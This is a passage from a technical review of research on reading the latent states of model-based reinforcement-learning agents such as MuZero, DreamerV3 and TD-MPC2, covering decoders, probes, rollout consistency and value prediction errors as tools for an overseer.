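The contrastive penalty is a consistency loss that moves each imagined state towards the encoded state of the same moment. A stop-gradient keeps the encoded state from moving towards the imagined one. The decoding penalty is a reconstruction loss on imagined states. Both penalties kept the imagined and encoded paths closer together in the plots, the contrastive one more so. In MountainCar, where the only reward comes at the goal, both also made the agent learn faster, though ordinary MuZero eventually reached the same score. In CartPole, which rewards the agent at every step, neither helped.

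They then tested the agents by giving them a real observation only every so many steps, so that they had to act on imagined states in between. All of them, including ordinary MuZero, still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, although the model had been unrolled for only three steps in training. So the ordinary agent's imagined states carried what the policy needed, even though they lay in a part of the latent space that contained no encoded states. Beyond ten steps, performance fell for every agent except one, which had the contrastive penalty and a latent state of four numbers. It kept solving the task with gaps of up to 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode. This result comes from a single run of each agent.

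### Decoding boards and screens

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, turned to real games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 × 15 board), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained one MuZero agent per game together with a decoder, whose layers mirror the encoder's in reverse order. For Go, the decoder has to rebuild all 18 planes of the input, which mark both players' stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. For Atari it rebuilds only the current colour frame, at 96 × 96 pixels. The full loss is

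$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{5} \ell_{\text{decoder}}(o_{t+k}, \hat o^k) + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{5} \ell_{\text{consistency}}(s_{t+k}, s^k)$$

where $\hat o^k$ is the decoded observation after k unrolled steps and $s_{t+k}$ is the encoded state of the same moment. In the board games the decoder loss has a weight of 1 and the consistency loss is switched off. In Atari the decoder's weight is 25, to make it learn the more complex images, and the consistency loss has a weight of 1. The agents are much smaller than the original MuZero. They use two or three residual blocks (groups of network layers) where the original has 16, and 16 to 18 simulations per move in training.

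To see whether the decoder weakened play, Guei and colleagues trained a second agent for each game with λ_d set to 0. They compared the Atari agents by average return and the board-game agents by Elo rating, a scale on which the point difference between two players corresponds to an expected share of wins.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Decoded picture before any unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
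| Go (9 × 9) | 1,089 Elo | 1,000 Elo | Stones accurate |
| Gomoku | 1,049 Elo | 1,000 Elo | Mostly accurate, a few false, blurred stones |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Ball missing |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Pacman and ghosts unclear |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Ball blurred |

The 89 Elo lead in Go, equivalent to 125 points from 200 games with a draw counted as half, is not good evidence that decoders improve play. When Guei and colleagues set the decoder's weight in Go to 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, the agents' ratings against the same baseline corresponded to 136, 77, 125 and 85 points out of 200. Luck in the games would usually move such a score by no more than 14 points either way, so most of this variation must come from the training runs or the weights, and the scores show no trend as the weight increases. The 89 Elo lead is a difference between two single training runs and is well within this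 variation. The results are compatible with a decoder that has no effect on playing strength, and also with a modest harm or benefit that one run per setting can't detect.

The pictures in the last column come from encoded states, where a good result is least surprising because the encoder has just received the board or screen. The missing ball in Breakout is more surprising. An agent can't average 359 points without repeatedly hitting the ball back, so its latent state very probably holds the ball's position in some form. But the ball covers only a few pixels, so a decoder that leaves it out incurs almost no penalty, even at a weight of 25. Anyone using the decoded frame to learn what the agent was tracking would miss the most important object on the screen. A probe trained to predict the ball's coordinates might well find it.

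Guei and colleagues also used the final network to compare positions from the last rounds of training with positions from the first rounds, when the agents still played badly. Decoding was worse on the early positions. The decoder drew blurred stones that weren't there, and in Atari it blurred or dropped bricks, ghosts and the Pong ball. The final agent rarely reaches such positions, and its network no longer trains on them, so they are a mild version of the unusual situations an overseer cares about. The pictures alone don't show whether the latent state or the decoder caused the errors.

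### Boards and screens further ahead

Guei and colleagues unrolled the model for 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, decoded the imagined states, and compared the resulting images with the real observations. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for small numbers of steps but were blurred by step 20. In Atari, the errors grew faster, mostly in small and moving objects. The score display, the Breakout paddle, Pacman, the ghosts and the Pong ball all blurred.

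The board results overstate how much the model has learned, because part of the task is copying. The dynamics function receives every move as an input, and Gomoku never removes a stone, so the board five moves later is the old board plus five stones at the points given by the moves. A model that left the board unchanged would still get 220 of the 225 points right. Go is a better test because a model must have learned something like the capture rule to predict which stones come off the board. When Guei and colleagues lowered the decoder's weight below 1 in Go, the one failure they report was in a ko, a position in which the players could capture single stones back and forth forever if the rules allowed it. The decoder misplaced stones there even without unrolling. Nobody seems to have scored decoded boards separately on the points where a capture had just occurred.

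To follow whole games, Guei and colleagues applied PCA to the observations and drew each game as a path. In the board games, the path decoded from states unrolled all the way from the opening position stayed close to the real one, even though the decoded boards had several wrong stones after long unrolling. In Atari, only the path decoded from states unrolled for five steps, the number used in training, stayed close. A PCA plot keeps the broad course of a game but loses individual stones, so it can only show whether the model is roughly on track.

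Guei and colleagues also measured errors over 500 recent and 500 early games, unrolling either from five steps before or from the start of the game. Errors generally grew with the number of steps and were larger on the early games. In Go and Gomoku, they were larger on the second player's moves, so they rose and fell from move to move. In Pong, they spiked at regular intervals because the model predicted the points at slightly the wrong moments. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors stopped growing after about 100 steps. Guei and colleagues suggest that the model may be keeping its errors from increasing indefinitely. However, errors would also stop growing if the model's latent state no longer matched the game and it predicted a typical screen, because a typical screen can differ from the real one by only a limited amount.

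For policies, values and latent states, these errors compare the unrolled prediction with the network's own prediction from the real observation. A value could therefore have a low error and still be wrong about the game. *What model does MuZero learn?* tests values against real outcomes.

### A decoded search tree

Unrolling along the moves an agent played leaves out most of what a search does, since the tree also contains moves nobody would make. Guei and colleagues therefore decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree and compared each decoded board with the true one. The two matched at legal positions, but the decoded boards were blurred at the others. One of the illegal positions came from placing a stone on an occupied point. Four came after the end of the game, and in the first of them White completed five in a row when Black had already won.

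MuZero's search normally produces such nodes because it checks the rules only at the root. Their share of the tree grew as the game neared its end and as the number of simulations rose, since fewer legal moves were left to explore. In the decoded tree, White's late five in a row did not affect the predicted values, which still favoured Black at the deeper nodes.

To check this beyond one tree, Guei and colleagues unrolled the model through 500 complete Gomoku games and then for another 100 steps after each game ended. The predicted value stayed close to the real result for about ten of those extra steps. Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero to treat a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network has targets for a few steps past the end. If Guei and colleagues' code does the same, ten steps is about twice as far as the targets extend. Gomoku games usually last 30 to 40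 moves, so the model had already been unrolled for that many steps before the game ended. Boards were blurred after only 20 steps, so information about who had won lasted longer than information about where the stones were, as one would expect from a loss that trains values directly.

In a board game, an overseer who knows the rules can replay the moves from the root to get the true position at each node of such a tree, without looking at a latent state. The decoded board is useful mainly as a sign of where the model's state has departed from the true one. Blur seems to be a useful sign of this, although Guei and colleagues show it in one example tree and don't measure how often a sharp picture is wrong. An overseer also can't ignore the blurred nodes, because their values go into the averages used to choose the move, and no training game supplied a correct value for a position reached by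 placing a stone on an occupied point.

### Strong play from inaccurate states

Guei and colleagues attribute the agent's ability to play well, even if the states deep in the tree are poor, to the averaging in Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch's Q is the mean over all simulations that passed through it, so individual errors can cancel. They averaged the predicted values over N consecutive steps, once from encoded states and once from imagined ones, and measured the gap between the two averages. They chose N = 1, 15 and 30 to match the average depth of the search tree. In Go and Gomoku, an average depth of 15 corresponds to 400 simulations and a depth of 30 to more than 10,000. In Pong, the tree reaches a depth of 15 with 50 simulations and 30 with a little over 400.

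In Go, the error for single values grew with unrolling. The error for averages of 15 or 30 values was much lower, probably because the network overestimates some positions and underestimates others. In Gomoku, the errors levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors are consistently in one direction.

Guei and colleagues turn this into an argument. Suppose each simulation through action i returns the true value μ_i plus an error δ. After n_i simulations the average is

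$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \frac{\delta_{i,1} + \delta_{i,2} + \dots + \delta_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

where Δ_i is the mean error. A classic result for tree search says that the search settles on the best action as the number of simulations grows, and this remains true if Δ_i shrinks to zero. Errors of +0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and +0.1 average to 0, and the search can ignore them. Four errors of +0.2 average to 0.2 however many there are. This does no damage if the model inflates every action by the same 0.2, since the search only compares actions, but it does if the model inflates one and not another.

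The argument's weak point is its assumption that Δ_i shrinks. Guei and colleagues base this on their measurements in Go and Gomoku, which don't show that it will hold in other games. The classic result also covers a different selection rule from MuZero's, which weights exploration by the policy prior. And the search returns more often to branches with high averages, including some that the model overrates, so the errors it collects may be biased upwards even if the model's errors balance out over all positions.

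Guei and colleagues' last experiment fits the idea that averaging works up to a point. They varied the number of simulations at play time and measured performance relative to 400 simulations. Go and Gomoku kept improving with more simulations, while Pong didn't change because the agent already scored near the maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues attribute this to value errors that build up as the tree deepens, which is plausible, but they didn't isolate the effect. Running the same search with the true simulator in place of the learned model would do so. Schrittwieser and colleagues did this for Go, and MuZero matched the perfect model even when it searched for 10 seconds per move after training with about 0.1 seconds per move. So in Go, any errors in the deep latent states do little or no harm to play.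 Breakout and Ms. Pacman still lack an equivalent test.

### Is an unmodified MuZero readable?

Guei and colleagues trained the decoder jointly with the agent. The decoder's error therefore also updates the encoder and the dynamics function, training both to preserve the board position. Their clear decoded boards show that MuZero can be trained to have readable states, but not that an ordinary MuZero has them. The theory of value equivalence gives no reason to expect that it does.

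Their own tests in Breakout suggest that the extra losses matter. The decoded frames were mostly wrong with decoder weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. Adding the consistency loss also made them much clearer. But a smaller decoder weight also slows the decoder's own learning, so some of the poor frames may come from an undertrained decoder rather than a latent state that lacks the information.

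A cleaner design trains the decoder without changing the agent. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, did this with EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero that learns Atari games from about two hours of play and, among other changes, adds a consistency loss. They trained one agent with the consistency loss and one without, froze both networks, and trained a decoder for each. Both decoders rebuilt the current frame well. On states unrolled one to five steps ahead, the decoder for the agent with the consistency loss still produced recognisable frames, but the other decoder did not.

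The agent without the consistency loss is close to an ordinary MuZero, so this result is some of the best evidence that an ordinary MuZero's imagined states are hard to read, though it doesn't establish why. Ye and colleagues conclude that the distribution of latent states shifts between the encoder and the dynamics function, the same separation that de Vries and colleagues saw in MountainCar. If they are right, a decoder trained on the imagined states might still recover the screen.

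Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of an unmodified MuZero in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained ordinary MuZero agents on Chaser and Climber, two games from Procgen, a set of Atari-like games that generate new levels. They trained a decoder alongside each agent, with a stop-gradient so that it couldn't influence the latent states. They compared these agents with ones that did learn from reconstruction, at the current step and after five unrolled steps. In Chaser, the ordinary MuZero's state held the precise position of the player's character only at the current step, while the agent with reconstruction kept it across several.

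Anand and colleagues present this as pictures with coloured circles around the objects that came through, so there are no scores to compare. The decoders also had different training objectives. The one on the ordinary agent minimised the average squared error. The reconstruction agent's loss added the single worst error in the image,

$$\mathcal{L}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i,j,f}(X_{ijf}-Y_{ijf})^2 + \max_{i,j,f}\,(X_{ijf}-Y_{ijf})^2$$

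where X and Y are the real and decoded images, i and j are the pixel's row and column, and f is the colour. The second term prevents the decoder from neglecting a small object, because one badly wrong pixel dominates it. The character may have been harder to see in the ordinary agent partly because its decoder had less reason to draw it. If the latent state fits two positions equally well, the picture with the least average squared error shows a faint character in both.

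Making the latent state readable also didn't always improve play. On unseen levels of Chaser, the ordinary agent and the one with reconstruction both had a normalised score of 0.24, although the second could track the character further into the future. A contrastive loss, which works in the latent space without decoding anything, raised the score to 0.89. In Climber, reconstruction raised the score from 0.42 to 0.76.

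For board games, no study appears to have trained a probe or a decoder on a frozen, unmodified MuZero. The experiment would need few resources. Guei and colleagues trained some small Go and Gomoku agents with neither a decoder nor a consistency loss, which makes them ordinary MuZero agents. Someone could freeze one, train one decoder on its encoded states and another on its imagined states, and compare the results with those from an untrained network and from predicting that the board hasn't changed. Guei and colleagues have published their code and the trained models that include decoders.

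Until then, the practical case for joint training depends on how much it weakens play. Guei and colleagues found no consistent loss of strength across five games. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, likewise found that a reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance roughly unchanged and made the model more faithful. Results are less favourable when data are scarce. In the bachelor's thesis *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, Popovici (2025) gave agents about 100,000 steps in each of Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pacman, with five to ten runs per setting. Reconstruction did not improve on ordinary MuZero in any of the three games and clearly hurt in Ms. Pacman. The consistency loss helped in Pong and Breakout but hurt in Ms. Pacman. The best loss weight in one game did not carry over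 to the others.

These comparisons are noisy. Popovici's ordinary MuZero averaged 7.4 in Pong, while Ye and colleagues' version, trained on the same amount of data, averaged −6.7, on a scale from −21 to 21. Two implementations of the same agent can therefore differ by as much as the effects under study. An overseer could probably get a readable MuZero with a small loss of playing strength where data are plentiful, but would have to measure the loss for each game where they aren't.

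AlphaZero raises fewer of these difficulties because it searches with the real rules. Every node in its tree is a real position, so an observer can follow its search on a board without decoding anything. The search does not show how the network judges a position, however. To study this, McGrath and colleagues in 2022 probed the network for concepts that human chess players use, and tracked when in training and where in the network the concepts appeared. The same probe on MuZero would be harder to interpret. If it indicated that White's king was safe in an imagined state ten moves ahead, an overseer could replay the moves on a real board, but the probe would be describing the latent state, which by then may correspond to a different position.

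## Which environment variables can be read from Dreamer-style states?

In a simulated control task, the simulator records the true physical state at every step, so a researcher can check a reading of the latent state against an exact answer. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used three such tasks to test DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, training four copies of each model per task on the true state and four on images. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a pole upright and hold it there. In CartPole, the only control is a force on the cart that carries the pole. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a small target. The true state has three numbers in Pendulum, five in CartPole and six in Reacher, and the transitions involve no randomness. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose easy tasks on purpose, since a model that can't learn the physics of these systems is unlikely to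 learn that of a robot.

### What a faithful model has to get right

Let f be the true transition, and let φ(s) be the latent state that the encoder computes from observations of the state s. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

$$\hat f(\phi(s), a) = \phi(f(s,a)) \ \text{ for all } s, a \qquad\qquad \phi(s)\neq\phi(s') \ \text{ whenever } s\neq s'$$

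where $\hat f$ is the model's dynamics function. The first condition concerns prediction. Suppose the agent pushes the cart to the right. Encoding the situation after the push must give the same vector as encoding the situation before it and then applying the dynamics function to the push. The second condition requires the encoder to keep every variable, whether or not the task depends on it. An encoder that merged the whole and the broken vase could still support perfect play, but it would fail here.

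Latent rollout consistency (LRC) tests the first condition. The model encodes the start of each recorded episode, unrolls for H steps along the recorded actions, and ends in an imagined state $\hat z_{e,H}$ for episode e. The target is $z_{e,H}$, the encoded state of what really happened by then. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compute an R² for each latent number and weight it by how much that number varies between episodes, which works out to

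$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar z_H$ is the average encoded state at step H. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. DreamerV3 draws random samples as it unrolls, so for that model they averaged 500 rollouts from the same starting point.

The latent numbers that vary most dominate the LRC score. If the condition of the vase accounted for 1% of the variation, a model that replaced it with its average would lose one percentage point. Like a consistency loss, LRC also can't detect that the encoder has dropped a variable. *world2vec*, by Gonzalez Laiz, Schneider and two colleagues, gives an example from a new world model trained on CartPole images. Training it to predict 40 steps ahead instead of one raised its LRC after one second from 0% to 89%, but the R² of a nonlinear probe for the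 physical state only went from about 0.38 to 0.39. The latent state had become easier to predict without holding more of the physics, so LRC needs to be measured alongside a probe.

### Positions and velocities

Each state variable has its own nonlinear probe, of the kind described earlier, and every error is given as a percentage of the shuffled-label control's error. For an angle, two probes predict the sine and the cosine, and the experimenters combine the predictions to report an error in degrees. All three models share one control, which takes the true state as input instead of a latent state. It therefore can't measure how much a large probe could memorise from Dreamer's latent state, and only the split by whole episodes guards against that.

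Positions and angles were easy to read, with errors of 0–7% in most conditions and little difference between models trained on states and on images. Velocity errors were 3–22%, and were much higher for models trained on images than for those trained on states. If guessing the average misses the pole's speed by 100° per second, a 10% error is 10° per second, and a forecast of the pole's angle will be 5° off after half a second even if the dynamics function is exact. In CartPole, prediction errors were also larger at high speeds, where the situation changes fastest and a forecast is most useful.

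This is probably because a single image doesn't show speed. TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel receive three frames at once, while DreamerV3 receives one and has to carry information from earlier frames in its memory h. The comparison slightly favours LeWorldModel, because its probe for image inputs reads three consecutive latent states and can infer speed from the change in position, even if no single state contains it.

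A linear probe can miss a variable even without the scrambling described earlier. If a latent state stored the pole's angle in degrees, it would determine the angle's cosine exactly. But a linear probe for the cosine would do badly over a full swing, because the cosine is not a linear function of the angle.

### High reward with poor prediction

When trained on images, none of the three models solved a task by modelling its dynamics faithfully. The clearest figures come from the later *world2vec* experiments, which measured LRC after one second and averaged it over the three tasks. The maximum reward is 1,000.

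| Model, trained on images | LRC after 1 s | Agreement between separate runs | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 43.4% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 87.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.0% | 99.5% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec (contrastive version) | 97.7% | 95.5% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

Reward and prediction quality have to be measured separately. TD-MPC2 balances the pole almost perfectly even though its model's latent predictions are nearly useless after a second. In CartPole, the contrastive version of world2vec predicts its latent states well but still can't swing up the pole.

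How each agent chooses its actions explains much of the table. DreamerV3's actor picks an action from the current encoded state without unrolling the model, so prediction errors that appear after ten steps can't affect its choice. TD-MPC2 normally plans only about three steps ahead and relies on its learned value beyond them. LeWorldModel has no policy or value because it learns without rewards, and it plans by unrolling. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained it on the true state of CartPole instead of images, its LRC at 30 steps was 99.9% and it scored 757. They suggest that the policy and value networks of the other two agents may encode predictive information that the dynamics function does not. Proofs by Letcher and colleagues and by Richens and colleagues show how this could happen.

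In the exact-simulator experiments described earlier, noise in the transitions lowered the reward but left every probe score perfect. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested exact transitions with noise in the encoder. Probe scores stayed high and the reward could too, but LRC at 30 steps collapsed because unrolling magnified small initial errors. The planner compared 50 random action sequences, carried out only the first action of the best one, and then replanned from a fresh observation, so errors could grow only within one short plan. Frequent new observations may protect DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 in the same way, but an overseer reading a 30-step forecast doesn't get that protection.

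Part of the low LRC may come from the test data. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own play, which becomes skilled and repetitive during training, while the test episodes use random actions with bursts of high energy. LeWorldModel trained on 1,000 such random episodes per task. But the DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 agents trained on the true state faced the same change of data, and their LRC at ten steps in CartPole was still 95% and 97%, respectively. So most of the drop in that task must come from learning through images.

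The agreement column gives the R² between the latent states of two separately trained copies of the same model after the best linear alignment. For DreamerV3 it is only 43%, so a probe fitted to one copy would probably fail on another. A developer who retrains the agent would have to label states and fit the probes again.

*Recovered or Memorized?* separately tests TD-MPC2 with 35 agents trained on Pendulum under seven settings. A linear map turns the agents' imagined states back into observations, and the imagined path is scored against the true one. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no motion scores 0. The test also scores a memoriser, which finds the nearest recorded observation and copies what followed it. With the standard settings and ten unrolled steps, TD-MPC2 scored 0.58 and the memoriser 0.28, and TD-MPC2 was significantly better in six of the seven settings. At 25 steps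 the standard agents scored −0.01, and agents did not do significantly better in any setting than predicting that the pole stays still.

Even the result at ten steps is modest, because simulators with deliberately wrong physics, including gravity off by a factor of up to 2.7, also scored about 0.59. The score also ignores timing, so a pole that swings along the right path too late is not penalised. The authors warn that equal scores don't mean that the model has recovered an equal share of the physics, and a linear map may miss what the latent states encode nonlinearly. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific diagnosis of long rollouts, arguing that world models tend to carry motion forward without modelling the forces that change it. Such a model would let a rising pole continue upwards when gravity should be slowing it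 down.

### Supplying the missing velocity

If the models predict poorly because they lack velocity, supplying it should fix the predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the image models on CartPole with the true speeds of the cart and the pole added to the encoder's input. The models received the speeds only while encoding, so the dynamics function had to carry them forward. Each cell below gives LRC after ten steps, then the velocity error relative to the control, both in per cent.

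| Encoder input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 / 2.3 | 97.4 / 1.2 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| Images, with earlier frames | 63.8 / 9.5 | 29.6 / 11.5 | 96.7 / 10.2 |
| Same images plus true velocities | 37.9 / 8.1 | 80.8 / 1.9 | 99.6 / 1.3 |
| A single image | not tested | 27.7 / 130.6 | 79.4 / 130.4 |
| A single image plus true velocities | not tested | 79.5 / 1.8 | 99.3 / 1.3 |

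The extra input helped TD-MPC2 most, raising its LRC from 30% to 81%. Three frames alone had already cut its velocity error from 131% to 11% but raised LRC by only two points. Either the dynamics function needs more precise velocity than the frames give, or the extra input also made the latent states easier to predict for some other reason. LRC also fails to reflect a missing variable in the LeWorldModel trained on single images, which scores 79% even though velocity can't be read from its states. It scores this high because the pole doesn't move far over ten steps, so the latent state changes little.

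DreamerV3 didn't benefit from having the exact velocities given to its encoder. Its LRC fell from 64% to 38%, although the paper's text describes the intervention as having no effect. Its velocity error hardly changed. Because the latent state still didn't hold the velocities accurately, the experiment can't show whether better velocities would fix DreamerV3's predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suspect a mismatch inside the RSSM, since the distribution q has access to the velocity but the distribution p, which is used for imagination, doesn't.

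Better predictions didn't raise reward much. TD-MPC2 already played well and changed little, and DreamerV3 did worse. LeWorldModel's reward rose from 151 to 178, while the copy trained on the true state scored 757. Swinging up the pole takes a coordinated series of pushes that lasts longer than 30 steps (less than a second), so a model can be accurate over 30 steps and still be of no use for planning the whole movement.

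Images also differ from the true state in being a complicated function of it. To isolate this effect, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained the models on CartPole's five state variables, including velocities, scrambled by zero to three layers of the lossless scrambling described earlier. LeWorldModel solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or more. Its LRC also fell. Its position error was about 0.5% with one layer and above 1.5% with two. On ordinary images, the error was slightly above 1%, and the model also failed the task.

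An error of 1% would look like a success in most probing studies, but an overseer couldn't tell from that score that the model's forecasts were too poor to plan with. The experiment shows that these models can receive all the information about a state and still fail to learn a usable form of it. It doesn't prove that the extra 1% caused the failure, because the dynamics also became harder to learn with each layer.

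Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as controlled counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, and they don't claim that every world model fails this way. They tested three families on deterministic tasks with a few variables. Results could be better or worse on tasks with randomness, hidden information or many more variables. *world2vec* suggests that training causes part of the problem. Its models improved greatly when they trained on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps and predicted the change in the latent state instead of the next state. Its developers chose both the metric and the method, so a test by another group would help.

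### Readings when the picture is full of noise

Plain backgrounds make environment variables easier to read than they would be in most applications. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called NoisyShape, in which a coloured shape appears on top of random video footage. The agent has four actions, which change the object's colour and jointly change its shape and size. The object's position and the video behind it are random at every step, and there is no reward. A good world model should keep colour, shape and size, which the agent's actions determine, but need not keep position, which does not help predict the future.

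Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the states of several RSSM models directly after encoding and after 15 imagined steps, close to the 16 over which Dreamer trains its actor. The probes recovered the random position almost perfectly from DreamerV3's encoded states, but their accuracy on the object's shape collapsed after 15 steps. The reconstruction loss explains both results, because most of the frame is noise that no dynamics function can predict. R2-Dreamer, a variant without reconstruction, already lost information at the encoding step.

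Their own model keeps Dreamer's RSSM but adds an attention module, so that only selected regions of the image reach the latent state. A separate stream handles the rest of the image for the reconstruction loss, and the model drops that stream when it imagines. The attention module learns to provide features from which a network can infer the agent's last action, and features that match from one frame to the next. With this filter, the probes read colour, shape and size almost perfectly after 15 steps. The model discarded most of the information about the object's position when that position was random, but kept it in a second version of the test where the object followed a predictable path.

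The figures cover three training runs in a one-object environment that Zhang and colleagues designed. The filter also has a drawback for anyone reading latent states, because it first discards things that the agent can't influence and that seldom matter for prediction. Zhang and colleagues report that adding reward prediction helps the model track objects that matter to the task but move without the agent's help, which implies that the default filter sometimes loses them. An overseer interested in bystanders would have to check that the filter keeps them.

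### The ball in Pong

Atari Pong depends on one small object, the ball, and the previous section described decoders that missed the ball in Breakout. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents with different kinds of world model and then froze the models. They let an outside controller, trained on the real game, play inside each model for up to 512 steps, and inspected the frames rather than using probes. All five models made visible mistakes. DreamerV3's ball disappeared. In other models, the ball reversed direction for no reason, or the paddle vanished or ignored the controller's actions.

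Lu and colleagues used an outside controller because rollouts under the agents' own policies looked consistent. An agent and its world model learn together, so the model fits the situations that the agent's usual behavior produces. An overseer who unrolls the model with the agent's own actor may therefore see a convincing game even if the model mispredicts what happens after an unusual action.

In a second test, Lu and colleagues trained a fresh policy entirely inside each frozen model, using the agent's own learning procedure, and then played it in the real game. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, STORM's original agent scored 18.7 and the new policy scored −21.0. The score fell from 19.7 to −9.6 with DIAMOND and from −5.5 to −20.9 with DreamerV3. The original DreamerV3 agent already lost most of its games, as it did in its published results with this little training data, so the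 title's "strong agents" fits only the other four of the five agents. Across 26 Atari games, the policy trained in DreamerV3's frozen model did worse than the original agent in 23.

The new policy may score low because the model failed to track the ball, because the policy learned to exploit some other error, or by chance, since each agent was trained only once. Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model may serve mainly to produce variations on recent experience, which stay useful as long as the model keeps learning from new play. They tested this by freezing the model partway through training while the policy kept learning. Performance dropped for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, dropped less for TWISTER, and didn't drop for Simulus, so the explanation is at best partial.

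Their remedy adds a second reconstruction loss that covers only the ball:

$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p\,(x_p - \hat x_p)^2}{\max\big(1, \sum_p m_p\big)}$$

where x and $\hat x$ are the real and predicted images, p runs over the pixel values, and m is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the size of the ball means that a tiny object counts as much as a large one would. On a fixed set of recorded games, with three training runs per setting, policies trained inside DreamerV3's model improved from −19.2 to −13.4, and the ball stayed visible and bounced off the paddle in the rollouts. The policies were still far from winning. The method also needs a person to name the important object in advance and a segmentation program to outline it. For an overseer that is an acceptable price for a few known hazards, but it does nothing for the ones nobody listed.

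### Finding variables without labels

Every probe described so far needs a list of variables and a source of correct labels. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - W_d f\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

where $W_d$ turns features back into activations and λ sets the pressure to use few of them. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. A person finds out which by looking at the moments when it is active. Researchers have used the method widely on language models.

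There is very little evidence about which environment variables can be read from Dreamer's states. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents the main public tool, WorldModelLens, as a common toolkit for inspecting world models. A researcher connects a model by supplying four functions that encode an observation, advance the latent state, give the starting state and draw a sample. Probes, sparse autoencoders and tests that overwrite an activation then run on any connected model without new code. The toolkit has adapters for all three versions of Dreamer and for TD-MPC2, IRIS and several other models.

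The only experiment Challagundla and colleagues report uses I-JEPA, an image model with no actions or rewards, and doesn't involve a sparse autoencoder. They tested whether the image patches the model attends to most are also the ones that most affect its prediction, and found little or no agreement in any of the four layers. They call the software an alpha release and say the full-scale study of Dreamer is still in progress. Some adapters rebuild an architecture instead of loading the published weights, so results from a rebuilt model might not hold for the original.

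A 2025 workshop paper by Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda studies sparse representations and circuits in DreamerV3's memory, and Zhang probes and edits two other designs, IRIS and DIAMOND. No study appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on Dreamer's states in a task with a known simulator and checked the features against the true variables. CartPole would be a natural starting point, since probes have already recovered its positions and, less accurately, its velocities. A sparse autoencoder would also share a weakness of Dreamer's decoder. The autoencoder's loss weights errors by their size in the latent state, so a variable that accounts for little of that state, like the vase, may get no feature.

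## How far can the values predicted inside the model be trusted?

An overseer could monitor an agent by reading the values its model predicts, for example by pausing the agent when the plan it is about to follow has a low or suspiciously high value. For this to work, the values would have to be accurate for every plan the search considers. MuZero's training corrects them only along actions the agent took, so the values of plans it seldom follows get little correction.

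He, Moerland and colleagues measured the resulting errors in *What model does MuZero learn?*. Starting from a real state, they take a sequence of h actions and compare the rewards that the environment pays with the rewards that the model predicts:

$$\text{value prediction error} = \Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

Here $r$ is the real reward and $\hat r$ is the reward predicted while unrolling from the encoded state. In the paper's version of Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step until the pole falls. If the pole would fall after six of eight pushes to the left, but the model predicts that it stays up for all eight, the error is almost 2.

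He and colleagues calculate a policy's error by averaging the signed differences over the sequences the policy would take, then taking the absolute value. A policy that is equally likely to follow a sequence overrated by 0.2 or one underrated by 0.2 therefore has an error of zero. These errors don't cancel for a monitor that reads one plan at a time. The measure also leaves out the value network, which estimates the rewards after step h. In Go, where no reward comes before the end, the measure would show almost nothing about the quality of the values.

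### Errors grow away from the agent's habits

He et al. trained ordinary MuZero agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Atari Breakout, all of which are deterministic.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Steps unrolled in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Search with the policy prior, against the prior alone | Better | Better | No better |
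| Search without the policy prior | Works in part | Fails | Fails |

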